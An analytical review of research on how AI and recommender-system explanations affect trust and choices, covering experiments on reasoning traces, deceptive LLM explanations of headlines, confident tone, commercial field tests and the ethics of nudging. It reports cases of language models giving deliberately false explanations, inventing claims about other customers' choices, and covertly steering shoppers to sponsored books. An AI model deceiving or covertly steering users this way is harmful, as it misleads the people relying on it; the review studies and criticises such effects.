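An explanation can help people decide whether an answer is right even if it doesn't describe the model. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Their participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but would struggle to solve the problems. Each person judged whether the AI's answers to eight problems were correct, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The AI was wrong on four of the eight.

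There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the AI's answer. The others also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or an explanation with arguments for and against it. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

The last column of the table shows the share of right answers that people accepted minus the share of wrong answers they accepted. It would be zero for someone who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

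| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Difference in acceptance, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 20.8 |

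Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, and traces helped people tell right and wrong answers apart as much as arguments for and against did. Only the one-sided explanations made people accept more wrong answers than they did with the answer alone, and the increase was four points.

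The two best formats worked differently. People with traces accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones, while people with arguments on both sides accepted somewhat more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The second pattern is better when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance.

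False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people accepted 75 percent of right answers and 54 percent of wrong ones from a system that was right 90 percent of the time, only about 7 percent of the answers they accepted would be wrong.

New information probably explains much of the improvement. Traces contain calculations that a reader can partly check. Even on problems they said they couldn't solve, participants judged 58.9 percent of the answers correctly with traces, compared with 46.7 percent with the answer alone. The explanations of wrong answers contained false information, which may have cancelled some of the benefit. The experiment had no group that saw equally long but uninformative text, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the form of the traces rather than their content.

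Participants also said that 83 percent of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5 percent of the traces. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations after seeing the answers, so participants were mistaking persuasive arguments for first-hand accounts of the AI's process, as Sarkar had feared.

### Reasoning about facts the user already has

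*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system look as if it thinks. On this account, people can then see the system as a possible expert, and they defer to it if they also believe that it knows more than they do. The appearance of thinking isn't enough by itself, since people don't defer to every human who thinks. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment.

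*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment with 752 people that comes close to testing the idea. Participants predicted which job candidates a company would hire. They and the AI saw the same ten past decisions and each new candidate's ratings for education and experience. For the last 20 of the 40 candidates, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than the other two. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating.

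Participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. Some saw only the message "AI is thinking" before the recommendation, while others saw a brief or a long version of its reasoning. For the last 20 candidates, participants agreed with the AI 77.3 percent of the time when shown no reasoning, 81.3 percent with the brief version and 81.7 percent with the long one. Both increases were statistically significant.

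The reasoning stated no new facts about the candidates, so it may have worked by keeping people's attention on education and experience, as highlighting them would. Of these experiments with full explanations, this one comes closest to showing an effect of salience. But the reasoning also drew conclusions from the ten past decisions, which could have been useful information for participants who hadn't spotted the pattern. It might also have led participants to judge the AI more competent than they had assumed.

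Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning made people use less of the information that they had and the AI lacked. Learning the personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with the brief version and 15.0 with the long one. However, they measured this improvement against accuracy on the first 20 candidates. People who saw the reasoning had been slightly more accurate on those candidates, so their smaller improvement doesn't prove that they made worse decisions about the last 20.

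### False explanations of news headlines

In other experiments, researchers have had language models argue for falsehoods. For *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 23,840 ratings from 1,192 people. About half of the participants judged news headlines and the rest judged trivia. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change the rating. Half the feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only a label, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also saw an explanation.

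GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the explanations by completing sentences such as "This is TRUE because...", and the researchers selected from the results. In one false headline, Planned Parenthood, an American abortion provider, was holding an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation supported it with details of a nationwide bus tour that would stop in Raleigh.

The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), covers only the headlines, with 589 people and 11,780 ratings. Leaving out the trivia may be an improvement, because one trivia example in the earlier version seems to be mislabelled. It counts the statement that a plane's black box is black as true, and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are in fact orange.

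Danry and colleagues report that a deceptive label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a deceptive label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. All four effects were statistically significant. The explanations probably had this additional effect mostly because they supplied invented or misleading evidence that participants had little means of checking during the task.

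Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, but this doesn't show that lies are more persuasive than the truth. If someone already doubts a false headline, their rating can't drop much further after an honest explanation of why it is false, but it can rise across most of the scale after a deceptive explanation of why it is true.

The researchers also compared logically valid explanations with invalid ones, counting an explanation as valid if the label would follow from it were it true. For false headlines, people believed invalid deceptive explanations significantly less than valid ones, by 0.35 points, about as much as an explanation added on average. People who respond only to the presence of a reason, as Langer and colleagues thought happened at the copying machine, wouldn't make this distinction. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.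 There were only 28 headlines, each with one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid texts may also have differed in other ways.

How reflective participants were, as measured by the Cognitive Reflection Test, didn't significantly change the effect of deceptive feedback, with or without explanations. This is consistent with the feedback working by giving people false information, which careful reasoning alone can't expose. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after reading deceptive explanations. They may have overestimated their ability to spot a falsehood, but the study didn't objectively test what they knew.

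### Longer and more confident texts

The clearest effects of form come from experiments that vary an explanation's length or tone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Some read the model's usual explanations. Others read versions that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Depending on the model, long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34.

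People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. To see whether the confidence was justified, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent. The result was 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with only the statement of confidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the models' internal probabilities, the figure was 75 to 78 percent.

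The longer texts contained more information, but none that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The additional confidence therefore seems to come mainly from length rather than content. The researchers' instructions determined the length, so a longer text was not a sign that the system was reliable on the subject, though people might reasonably have assumed it was.

Chen and colleagues found no difference between brief and long reasoning. Their brief version already contained a complete argument, and the long one added two more that reached the same recommendation. Perhaps extra length persuades people less once they have seen one complete argument.

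In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read an AI system's moral judgment of a scene and the reasoning behind it. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and put an error into the rest. They also varied the tone by swapping in words such as "perhaps" or "definitely".

| Tone | People who reported an error | Agreement with the judgment, out of 7 | Trust in the system, out of 7 |
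|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

A confident tone made people significantly less likely to report an error but hardly changed their agreement or trust. Park and colleagues conclude that confidence makes people scrutinize the reasoning less. However, the percentages in the table seem to include reasoning without errors, because people reported problems in about 58 percent of the flawed texts on average, which is higher than the figure in any row. Part of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms.

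Tone also conveys information. "Definitely" means that the system is certain, but here the researchers assigned that certainty at random, so a reader who takes the word at face value has received false information. A reader who relaxes because the sentence sounds fluent and assured is responding to its form, as someone might to a bright colour.

People found omissions hardest to notice. They reported an error in 69 percent of texts that contradicted themselves and 66 percent of those with invented details, but only 39 percent of those that left out an important step. (They also reported errors in 15.5 percent of the intact texts.) An explanation that cites the loan applicant's income in her favor but leaves out her debt makes this kind of omission. Omissions were also the most common error the researchers found in unaltered reasoning from six models.

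### Texts that help people judge an answer

The wording of an explanation can also carry useful information. Steyvers and colleagues found that people distinguished right from wrong answers significantly better than with the usual explanations when "I am sure" came with answers to which the model assigned a high probability, and "I am not sure" with answers to which it assigned a low one. This was a simulation, in which the researchers selected cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Nobody used a system whose wording matched consistently. People could better recognise a doubtful answer, but they didn't answer more of the questions correctly themselves because they didn't know what to replace it with.

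Links to sources can help too. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. It also identified inconsistencies within an explanation as a cue that an answer may be unreliable. But sources only give people new information if they look at them, and Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1 percent of people who see the summaries in Google's search results click on a source. For people who don't click, a link may only make the text look more reliable.

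Sarkar suggests that a model asked to explain itself should first state that it can't, and then offer arguments for and against its answer. Sarkar thinks such texts can encourage critical thinking as long as people don't mistake them for a description of the model. Lack and colleagues go further and would discourage asking models to give users reasons at all. In the exam experiment, people who saw any of the four kinds of text told right answers from wrong ones better than people who saw only the answer, which is evidence against such a broad rule. The experiment gives some support to Sarkar's proposal, but none of its participants saw the disclaimer, and arguments against an answer could also lead people to reject correct ones. People who saw both sides accepted 67.7 percent of the right answers, while people who read the trace accepted 75 percent.

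## Recommender systems and explanations in use

Recommender systems suggest films, books, news articles and products, and many give a reason, such as "because you watched" followed by a title. Researchers have tested these explanations for more than 25 years, often by checking whether people accept the recommended item. Acceptance matters to a shop, but it doesn't show that customers knew what they were getting.

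### Selling a book and describing it

Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl ran the best-known early test in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000). Their system used the ratings of people with similar tastes, called neighbours, to predict how much a user would like a film. They showed users 21 displays explaining a prediction and asked, for each one, how likely they would be to see the film. A simple bar chart of the neighbours' ratings scored highest, followed by a statement of how often the system had been right in the past. Some displays scored lower than no explanation.

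Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney argued in *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion* (2005) that this kind of test rewards explanations for promoting an item, whether or not people like it afterwards. They proposed asking for two ratings. A person sees an explanation for a book, but not its title or author, and rates how much they expect to like it, then tries the book and rates it again. Subtracting the second rating from the first shows how far the explanation misled them, with a positive difference if they expected too much and a negative one if they expected too little.

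Suppose someone rates three books from 1 to 5 after reading each of three explanations, and again after trying the books:

| | With explanation A | With explanation B | With explanation C | After trying the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Book 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Book 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average difference from the last column | +2 | 0 | 0 | |

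Explanation A would sell the most books, but it doesn't inform the reader, because it raises expectations two points too high on average. Explanations B and C both have an average difference of zero, but C's average is zero only because its errors of −3, +1 and +2 cancel out. C made the reader expect least from the best book, so only B is useful. Researchers therefore also need to check whether the first ratings rise and fall with the second.

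Bilgic and Mooney had 34 people rate books after seeing an explanation and again after "trying" them. The chart of neighbours' ratings, which had performed best in the 2000 study, made people overrate books by about 0.7 points out of 5. Explanations based on keywords or on the person's own earlier ratings caused no overrating on average. But only the ratings given after the keyword explanation correlated significantly with the later ratings, and that correlation was weak. "Trying" a book meant reading its Amazon page, which is itself designed to sell books.

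The measure is harder to use in a live product because people try only the recommendations they accept. If an explanation puts a customer off a book, rightly or wrongly, the shop never gets that customer's second rating. The measure also requires a comparison group that sees no explanations, since people may overrate books from the blurb alone.

Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff included the same distinction in a widely used list of seven goals for explanations. A persuasive explanation convinces people to try or buy an item, while an effective one helps them make good decisions. In *Explaining recommendations*, Tintarev (2009) says effective explanations help people find items they still like after trying them and discard items they wouldn't like. An explanation can therefore be effective when it leads someone not to buy. Transparency, or showing how the system works, is a separate goal,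 because someone may learn what a book is like without finding out why the system picked it. Effectiveness in this sense also concerns one item, not a skill that people keep.

### Asking people whether an explanation is effective

Many researchers now skip the second rating. *Display Content, Display Methods and Evaluation Methods of the HCI* (2025), a survey of the field, finds that most studies ask people for their impressions. To measure effectiveness, studies typically ask people whether they agree that "this explanation helps me determine how well I will like this movie". People can't know this before they have seen the film. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025), participants rated effectiveness highly even when there was no explanation, probably because they were also judging the film.

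In *From latent factors to language*, Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025) had 326 people rate explanations of film recommendations for effectiveness and persuasion separately, as well as for transparency, trust and satisfaction. Their system describes each person as a mixture of typical viewers inferred from everyone's ratings. If someone is 70 percent a type that would give a film 5 stars and 30 percent a type that would give it 3, the system predicts a rating of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4. Some explanations drew on these types, while others drew on films the person had liked, which the system doesn't directly use when it recommends a new one.

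People generally liked all the explanations, with moderate differences between them. A "because you liked" explanation can evidently please people without describing how the system works. The language model that wrote the texts was also instructed to "spark curiosity and interest", which is a persuasive goal.

Readers may not notice when an explanation of a recommendation is wrong. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) compared how 216 people and 14 language models rated explanations, with separate questions about whether an explanation was convincing and whether it helped the reader understand the recommendation. Neither the people nor the models reliably detected non-factual content, so a reader's feeling of having understood is poor evidence that the explanation is accurate.

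### Greener coffee and hotels

In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) openly used explanations as nudges and measured what people chose. Their 529 participants stated their preferences for instant coffee or a hotel in Vienna, then chose among four recommendations that matched those preferences about equally well. Two of the four had a green feature, such as recyclable packaging or an environmental certificate.

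One group read only how each item matched their preferences. The other three groups also saw a green badge on the two greener items and a sentence about the green feature. The sentence either named the feature plainly, described its benefits ("helping preserve the planet for generations to come") or said that many other customers had chosen the item because of it. The ratings in the table are adjusted for differences between participants.

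| What the explanation said about the green feature | Chose a greener item | Explanation helped them choose, out of 7 | Explanation was clear, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 5.34 | 6.11 |
| Named it plainly | 54% | 5.81 | 6.17 |
| Described its benefits | 69% | 5.84 | 6.22 |
| Said that others chose it | 67% | 5.74 | 6.15 |

People found the plain sentence about as helpful as the other two, but it hardly changed what they chose. Researchers who had relied on a questionnaire would have missed the difference. The badge and the plain sentence together also made the green feature conspicuous, so drawing attention to a relevant fact was apparently not enough here. (The confidence interval is wide, and the true share with the plain sentence could be anywhere from about 41 to 65 percent.)

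Halimeh and colleagues conclude that the presentation changed people's choices while the facts stayed the same. This is plausible for the sentences about benefits, since most people already know what recycling is for. Those sentences are probably nudges by Hansen's definition. The sentences about other customers, however, make a new factual claim. The researchers instructed the language model to report what similar customers "actually did", but gave it only the participant's preferences and the item's features. It had no sales or booking data, so it must have made these claims up. Their fact check covered the green feature but not the claims about customers. An Econ who believed that an item was popular might reasonably choose it, so this explanation is closer to deception than to a nudge.

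People in every group reported high satisfaction with their choice, but they gave that rating immediately after choosing. Nobody drank the coffee or stayed at the hotel, so the experiment has no later rating to compare it with. To find out whether the choices were better by people's own standards, the researchers could have measured environmental values beforehand and checked whether the explanations mainly influenced people who cared about the environment. Instead, they measured these values only after the choice and used them to adjust the results.

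### Sales alerts at LinkedIn

LinkedIn's test is unusual because employees read the explanations while doing their normal jobs. *CrystalCandle* (Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad, 2021) describes software, earlier called Intellige, that turns feature attributions into sentences for sales staff. A model predicts which business customers are likely to buy more, for example more space for job adverts. The software scores each feature with a method such as LIME or SHAP, puts the values of the highest-scoring features into ready-made sentences, and shows these in an alert. One alert describes a customer as "extremely likely to upsell", partly because its paid job posts rose from 10 to 15 in the last month. By the end of 2020, more than 5,000 sales representatives had access to these recommendations.

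The company first compared clicks on the new alerts with clicks on older ones, which followed fixed rules such as flagging any customer whose job adverts got 10 percent more views. In one line of business, staff clicked on 5.9 percent of the new alerts and 2.4 percent of the old ones. In another, the figures were 2.3 and 1.7 percent. Yang and colleagues call this adoption, but staff had to click through to an account to see the detailed reasons, so a click may show only that someone wanted to read them. The comparison also wasn't randomised, and the new alerts differed from the old ones in their predictions as well as their text.

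In the second test, which ran for three months, the company randomly divided each representative's customers into two groups and showed alerts for only one group. The upsell rate is the share of sales opportunities that ended in a larger purchase.

| | With alerts | Without alerts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job adverts: upsell rate | 17.0% | 14.0% | 0.084 |
| Job adverts: average spending per customer | $65,733 | $32,626 | 0.074 |
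| Recruiting product: upsell rate | 9.6% | 5.9% | 0.214 |
| Recruiting product: average spending per customer | $25,863 | $2,908 | 0.071 |

All four results favour the alerts, but none is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The p-value for spending on job adverts is also hard to reconcile with the paper's standard errors, which would imply a much smaller p-value.

The differences may also exaggerate what LinkedIn gained. Sales staff have limited time, and some said the alerts prompted them to work on customers they might not otherwise have considered. If they took that time from customers without alerts, sales would rise in one group and fall in the other. Assigning whole sales teams to work with or without alerts would have avoided this problem.

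Even a clear result would not have shown the effect of the explanations, because customers in the other group had no alert. Each alert contained a prediction and the reasons for it, and the prediction alone ("extremely likely to upsell") might have worked just as well. To test this, LinkedIn would have had to show some staff the prediction without the reasons.

The company also did not test what staff understood. Ten of them gave the alerts an average helpfulness rating of 3.5 out of 5. Some had found early versions confusing. For example, "Distinct countries of job posts changed value" could refer to where the job seekers were or to where the employer was looking. Revenue could have risen despite such misunderstandings, as long as staff called the right customers.

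### Tests on streaming and news services

Netflix has published a much larger test, which did compare explanations with none. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) covers five weeks of use by tens of millions of members on the mobile app. A language model wrote sentences that described a title and compared it with one the member already knew. One sentence called a film a "funny, heartfelt holiday romance" and likened it to *My Secret Santa*. Other language models checked each sentence before it could appear.

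Members who saw explanations watched 0.2 percent more content that was new to them and had 0.3 percent more browsing sessions that ended in a successful play. Both increases are relative and statistically significant. If 60,000 of every 100,000 sessions ended in a play without explanations, about 180 more would do so with them. Kong and colleagues point out that this adds up to a lot at Netflix's scale.

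They also conclude that the explanations were useful to members, which is harder to establish. They don't say how long someone had to watch for a play to count as successful, or whether people liked what they found. Comparing how many people finished the new titles they started would be a rough substitute for the second rating. The explanations may also have worked by telling people what the film was about. Testing a version with the description but without the comparison to a familiar title would show whether the stated reason mattered.

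The sentences contain little information about how the recommender works. The language model wrote them for each title rather than for each member, and another system then picked the one that best fit the member. So the sentence a member read as the reason for a recommendation was a description chosen after the recommendation was made.

The Dutch news service Blendle came closer to testing whether a true account of the system matters. *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (ter Hoeve, Odijk and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that changes one feature of an article at a time and measures how much the ranking changes. The features that change the ranking most become the explanation. For fourteen days, half of the users got reasons based on this method. The other half got reasons from simple rules, such as "Because you seem to like a long read every now and then",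 which could be true of the reader without being the reason the article was shown.

The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they read. After seeing a faithful reason, users opened an article within two minutes 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.1 percent for the other reasons. But people looked at only about a third of the available reasons, so the test is weak evidence of how they would respond to explanations they couldn't miss. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes an earlier test that found no significant effect of showing explanations at all, although users had said in a survey that they wanted them.

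Blendle's refunds were also a natural version of the second rating, since users could buy single articles and ask for their money back if they weren't satisfied. An explanation that raised both purchases and refunds would have been persuasive but not effective. Ter Hoeve and colleagues compared how much people read but did not compare refund rates.

Live tests in online shops can be harder to interpret. *Enabling Explainable Recommendation in E-commerce with LLM-powered Product Knowledge Graph* (2024) reports that clicks rose by 5.9 percent and purchases by 7.2 percent when sneaker recommendations came with labels such as "Same Brand". But the new system also recommended different shoes, which could explain the whole increase.

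### Why there are so few published tests

The published field evidence is thin, and all of these tests measured clicks, reading, viewing or sales. These measures can show that an explanation changed behaviour, but not that anyone understood more.

One reason for the shortage is that many companies have not built explanations to test. In *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability* (2026), engineers who work on news recommenders were mostly positive about explanations but had prioritized other projects, such as improving the recommendations. Some also cited their data infrastructure or a lack of time as reasons.

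Companies that do run tests have commercial reasons to keep the details private. Netflix withheld its quality criteria and the names of its models, and reported only the results it considered most relevant to helping people discover new titles. Blendle published its daily reading figures on an altered scale "for competitiveness reasons".

A company also has little to gain from announcing that its explanations reduced sales or misled customers, so published results are probably more favourable than unpublished ones. Blendle's finding of no difference is only a partial exception, because the company wanted to know whether it could introduce faithful explanations without people reading less, so this was a favourable result.

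## Whether steering by explanation is acceptable

An explanation can raise a shop's sales and still give customers grounds for complaint. Thaler and Sunstein defend a nudge only if it leaves people better off by their own judgment, they can easily choose otherwise, and its designer could defend it in public. An explanation can meet some of these conditions but not others.

### Better off by the user's own judgment

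Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, gives a reason to doubt that the first condition can be checked by asking people afterwards whether they are glad of their choice. Research in behavioural economics suggests that people often form their preferences only when they have to choose, and that the presentation of the options influences those preferences. A customer who takes the fruit because it is at the front of the counter may be happy with it, but might have been just as happy with the cake if that had been at the front. Either arrangement would then make the customer better off "as judged by themselves", so the cafeteria director can't use the condition to choose between them.

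One reply is that the customer has a true preference, the one a perfectly rational version of them would act on. Hausman answers that the same research gives good reasons to doubt that this "inner Econ" exists. Lichtenberg is less troubled in *For Your Own Good* (2016). People want to eat cake and also want to stay healthy into old age, so a nudge toward fruit serves a desire they really have. But a nudge toward cake does too, so someone still has to decide which desire the nudge should serve.

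Hausman wants choice architects to admit that they rely on their own view of what is good for people. They can use rules of thumb, for example that fruit is healthier than chocolate mousse and that better health is good for most people. Because these rules don't fit everyone, he prefers nudges, which people can ignore, to bans.

The problem is smaller for a loan officer, because the bank can judge the officer's decisions by whether borrowers repay. Hausman also sets aside mistakes that come from false beliefs. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned, and we can see that this is a mistake without a theory of her true preferences. People who relied on Li and Yin's invented scores similarly had false beliefs about the system's reasons. The condition is weakest where there is neither an external standard nor a false belief, as when an explanation leads someone to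 pick one pleasant film over another.

### An easy way out

Most explanations seem to meet the second condition, since a highlight takes no effort to ignore. But the rest of the software can make a recommendation hard to refuse, for example if officers can approve a loan with one click but must write a justification whenever they go against the recommendation. Sunstein describes a commercial version in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), in which a customer can subscribe to a service with one click but has to travel to an inconvenient place and attend meetings to cancel. He mentions laws based on the idea that leaving should be as easy as joining.

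Some critics doubt that an easy opt-out is enough to make steering acceptable. Sunstein has written about "choice engines", AI systems that help people choose by filling gaps in their information and correcting their biases. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects that even a choice engine built with good intentions steers people toward choices they would not have made on their own, and that an opt-out doesn't make this libertarian. If the objection covers every influence, it also counts against a friend's good advice, which can lead people to choices they wouldn't have made alone. The objection is stronger when people don't know which way the system is steering them, as in Fukuchi and Yamada's trading simulation.

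### A method the designer could defend

For the third condition, Thaler and Sunstein borrow the publicity principle from the philosopher John Rawls. In its simplest form, the principle forbids a government to choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. One reason they give is that a government that breaks this rule risks embarrassment if the truth comes out. Their more important reason is that a government should respect the people it governs.

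A bank could comfortably tell its officers that it highlights the input that counted most in the recommendation, but it would have more trouble telling them that it highlights whichever figure is most likely to make them approve. Both rules could produce the same screen on a given day, so the principle applies to the bank's rule for choosing what to highlight rather than to the screen itself.

However, being able to defend a method in public is different from telling the people it affects. Fukuchi and Yamada published how their robot chose which arguments to stress, but a trader who used it wouldn't learn this from the screen. Pelle Hansen and Andreas Jespersen argue in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that a nudge can satisfy the publicity principle and still be unacceptable. Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) concludes that individual consent can justify manipulation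 but that transparency alone can't. On that view, a notice on the bank's website wouldn't excuse a manipulative display, but a loan officer's consent could. An officer who knows they tend to overlook debts late in the day, for example, could ask the software to make debts look alarming after four o'clock.

### Whose interest the display serves

All three conditions assume that someone can be held accountable for the nudge, but several parties usually shape what a loan officer sees on the screen. The software vendor decides how to calculate the scores, which comparison group to use and how the highlight looks. The bank decides which inputs its officers see and whether approvals count toward a sales target. If a language model writes the reasons, the text may contain an argument that nobody at the vendor or the bank has read.

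Sunstein holds that manipulation requires an intentional manipulator. If a language model has picked up a confident tone, and loan officers approve more loans as a result, it may be hard to identify anyone who intended that effect. The bank would still be responsible for checking how its software affects decisions.

Sunstein also explains why a designer's motives matter to someone who cares only about people's welfare. Choosers usually know their own interests best, so a designer who wants to help them can normally just inform them. If the designer manipulates them instead, it is tempting to conclude that the designer is acting out of self-interest. Sunstein considers the ethical objection to manipulation strongest when the motive is selfish and the influence succeeds in bypassing deliberation. In *Brave new world?* (2025), he warns that self-interested designers might use choice engines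 to exploit people's biases, and calls for legal safeguards.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested this kind of conflict of interest in two experiments with 2,012 people. Participants shopped for books using tools that ranged from ordinary search results to an AI system that covertly promoted sponsored titles. The AI system steered many participants to the sponsored books, and few noticed. After the researchers explained what the system had been set up to do, the share of people who valued their selection fell by only about 5 percentage points, and the vast majority kept their book.

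The researchers take this as a sign that the influence was more than superficial compliance. Judged by the customers' own opinions, the influence did little harm. But Hausman would expect this result if the conversation had helped form the preferences by which customers later judged the book. They might have been just as content with an unsponsored book that cost less or suited them better.

In the loan example, the applicant may have the most at stake but never sees the screen. Under libertarian paternalism, the test is whether the officer is better off and free to refuse. That test leaves out an applicant who is denied a loan, or given one she can't repay, because the display steered the officer, so an employer could satisfy every officer and still treat applicants unfairly.

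### Control over one's own deliberation

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object to nudges that would meet all three conditions. *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes their 2010 article, which distinguishes freedom, which concerns the alternatives people can choose, from autonomy, people's "control over their own evaluations and deliberation". They argue that a nudge leaves freedom almost unchanged, but that it diminishes people's autonomy if it pushes them toward one choice by means other than rational persuasion, because their actions then partly reflect the choice architect's tactics.

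Hausman and Welch imagine that subliminal messages work and that a government flashes "Brush your teeth!" during television programmes. They think this could threaten liberty in a broad sense more than fining drivers who don't wear seat belts does. Unlike a viewer who brushes because of the message, a driver who buckles up to avoid a fine has weighed the options, even though the government has made one of them worse.

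A yellow highlight is not subliminal, and the officer can ask what it means. Hausman and Welch also make concessions that would cover many explanations. They accept influences that nobody can avoid, and they do not object to measures such as cooling-off periods, which counteract hasty judgment without favouring an option. Software that prompts officers for their own view before showing a recommendation resembles a cooling-off period. Hausman and Welch also ask whether a nudge distorts a decision more than the person's own failings would have. If the officer would otherwise have relied on the largest number, highlighting a relevant figure takes little away from their deliberation.

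A possible reply is that no human persuasion is purely rational. Hausman and Welch agree that an argument may succeed because of a soft smile or an air of authority. They still see a large difference in aim between offering people facts and valid arguments, and exploiting their inattention to get a choice they don't judge to be best. (Levy's reply, that well-designed nudges are themselves reasons, would remove the objection for any highlight that works as honest advice.)

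Hausman later took a milder view of one part of the objection. *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism* (Hausman 2018) lists eleven ways of influencing people without coercion, including informing, educating, confusing, deceiving and nudging in a narrow sense. Hausman finds informing and educating ethically unobjectionable as methods, and thinks governments should not deceive or confuse people. He isn't much disturbed by the charge that nudging is disrespectful. Builders put handrails on stairs because people are prone to fall, and a good default can similarly prevent a mistake in a decision.

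A handrail is the same for everyone, however, and Hausman says the case would be different if a policy singled out some social group as prone to bad choices. Personalised explanations go further and single out individuals. Software that learns that one officer gives in to confident wording, and then words its reasons confidently for that officer, is harder to compare to a handrail. Hausman also thinks it is better to inform and educate people than to nudge them when doing so works equally well and costs little more, because it makes them more competent. By that standard, a designer who could offer an explanation that teaches officers to judge debt should have a reason for using a highlight instead.

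### Explanations that pass for reasons

An explanation is presented as the reason a system recommended something, whereas the position of a dish on a counter makes no claim about the dish. The particular objection to steering by explanation is that people who would be wary of an advertisement may be less wary of a reason. They think they are deliberating, and in a sense they are, but someone else has selected the material to get a certain result.

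Sunstein's account of manipulation helps to separate the cases. In 2015 he defined manipulation as influence that doesn't "sufficiently engage" people's ability to reflect and deliberate. Calorie labels and reminders normally don't count, because it is hard to object to someone who is just providing facts. But he adds that a charge of manipulation "would not be unreasonable" if a disclosure focuses people's attention on one of many aspects of a situation. His example is a compulsory label on genetically modified food, which critics say alarms people about a real feature that gives no objective cause for concern. That qualification also fits feature attributions.

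True statements can also mislead by their framing. Sunstein imagines officials warning people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple unless they change their behaviour, when it would rise only from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. He considers this mildly manipulative. If the applicant earns 80,000 dollars and the average is 50,000, a loan explanation could mislead in the same way by correctly stating that her income is 60 percent above average while leaving out that her debt is 67 percent above average.

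Sunstein deliberately leaves the word "sufficiently" open and treats it as a matter of degree. He says that a justified sense of betrayal afterwards is often the mark of manipulation. The bank could check for this by telling officers how it chose their explanations and asking whether they feel they had a fair chance to decide. This would be only a partial check, because Sunstein's standard is objective. It depends on whether the influence actually engaged people's deliberation, and people can wrongly believe that it did or that it didn't.

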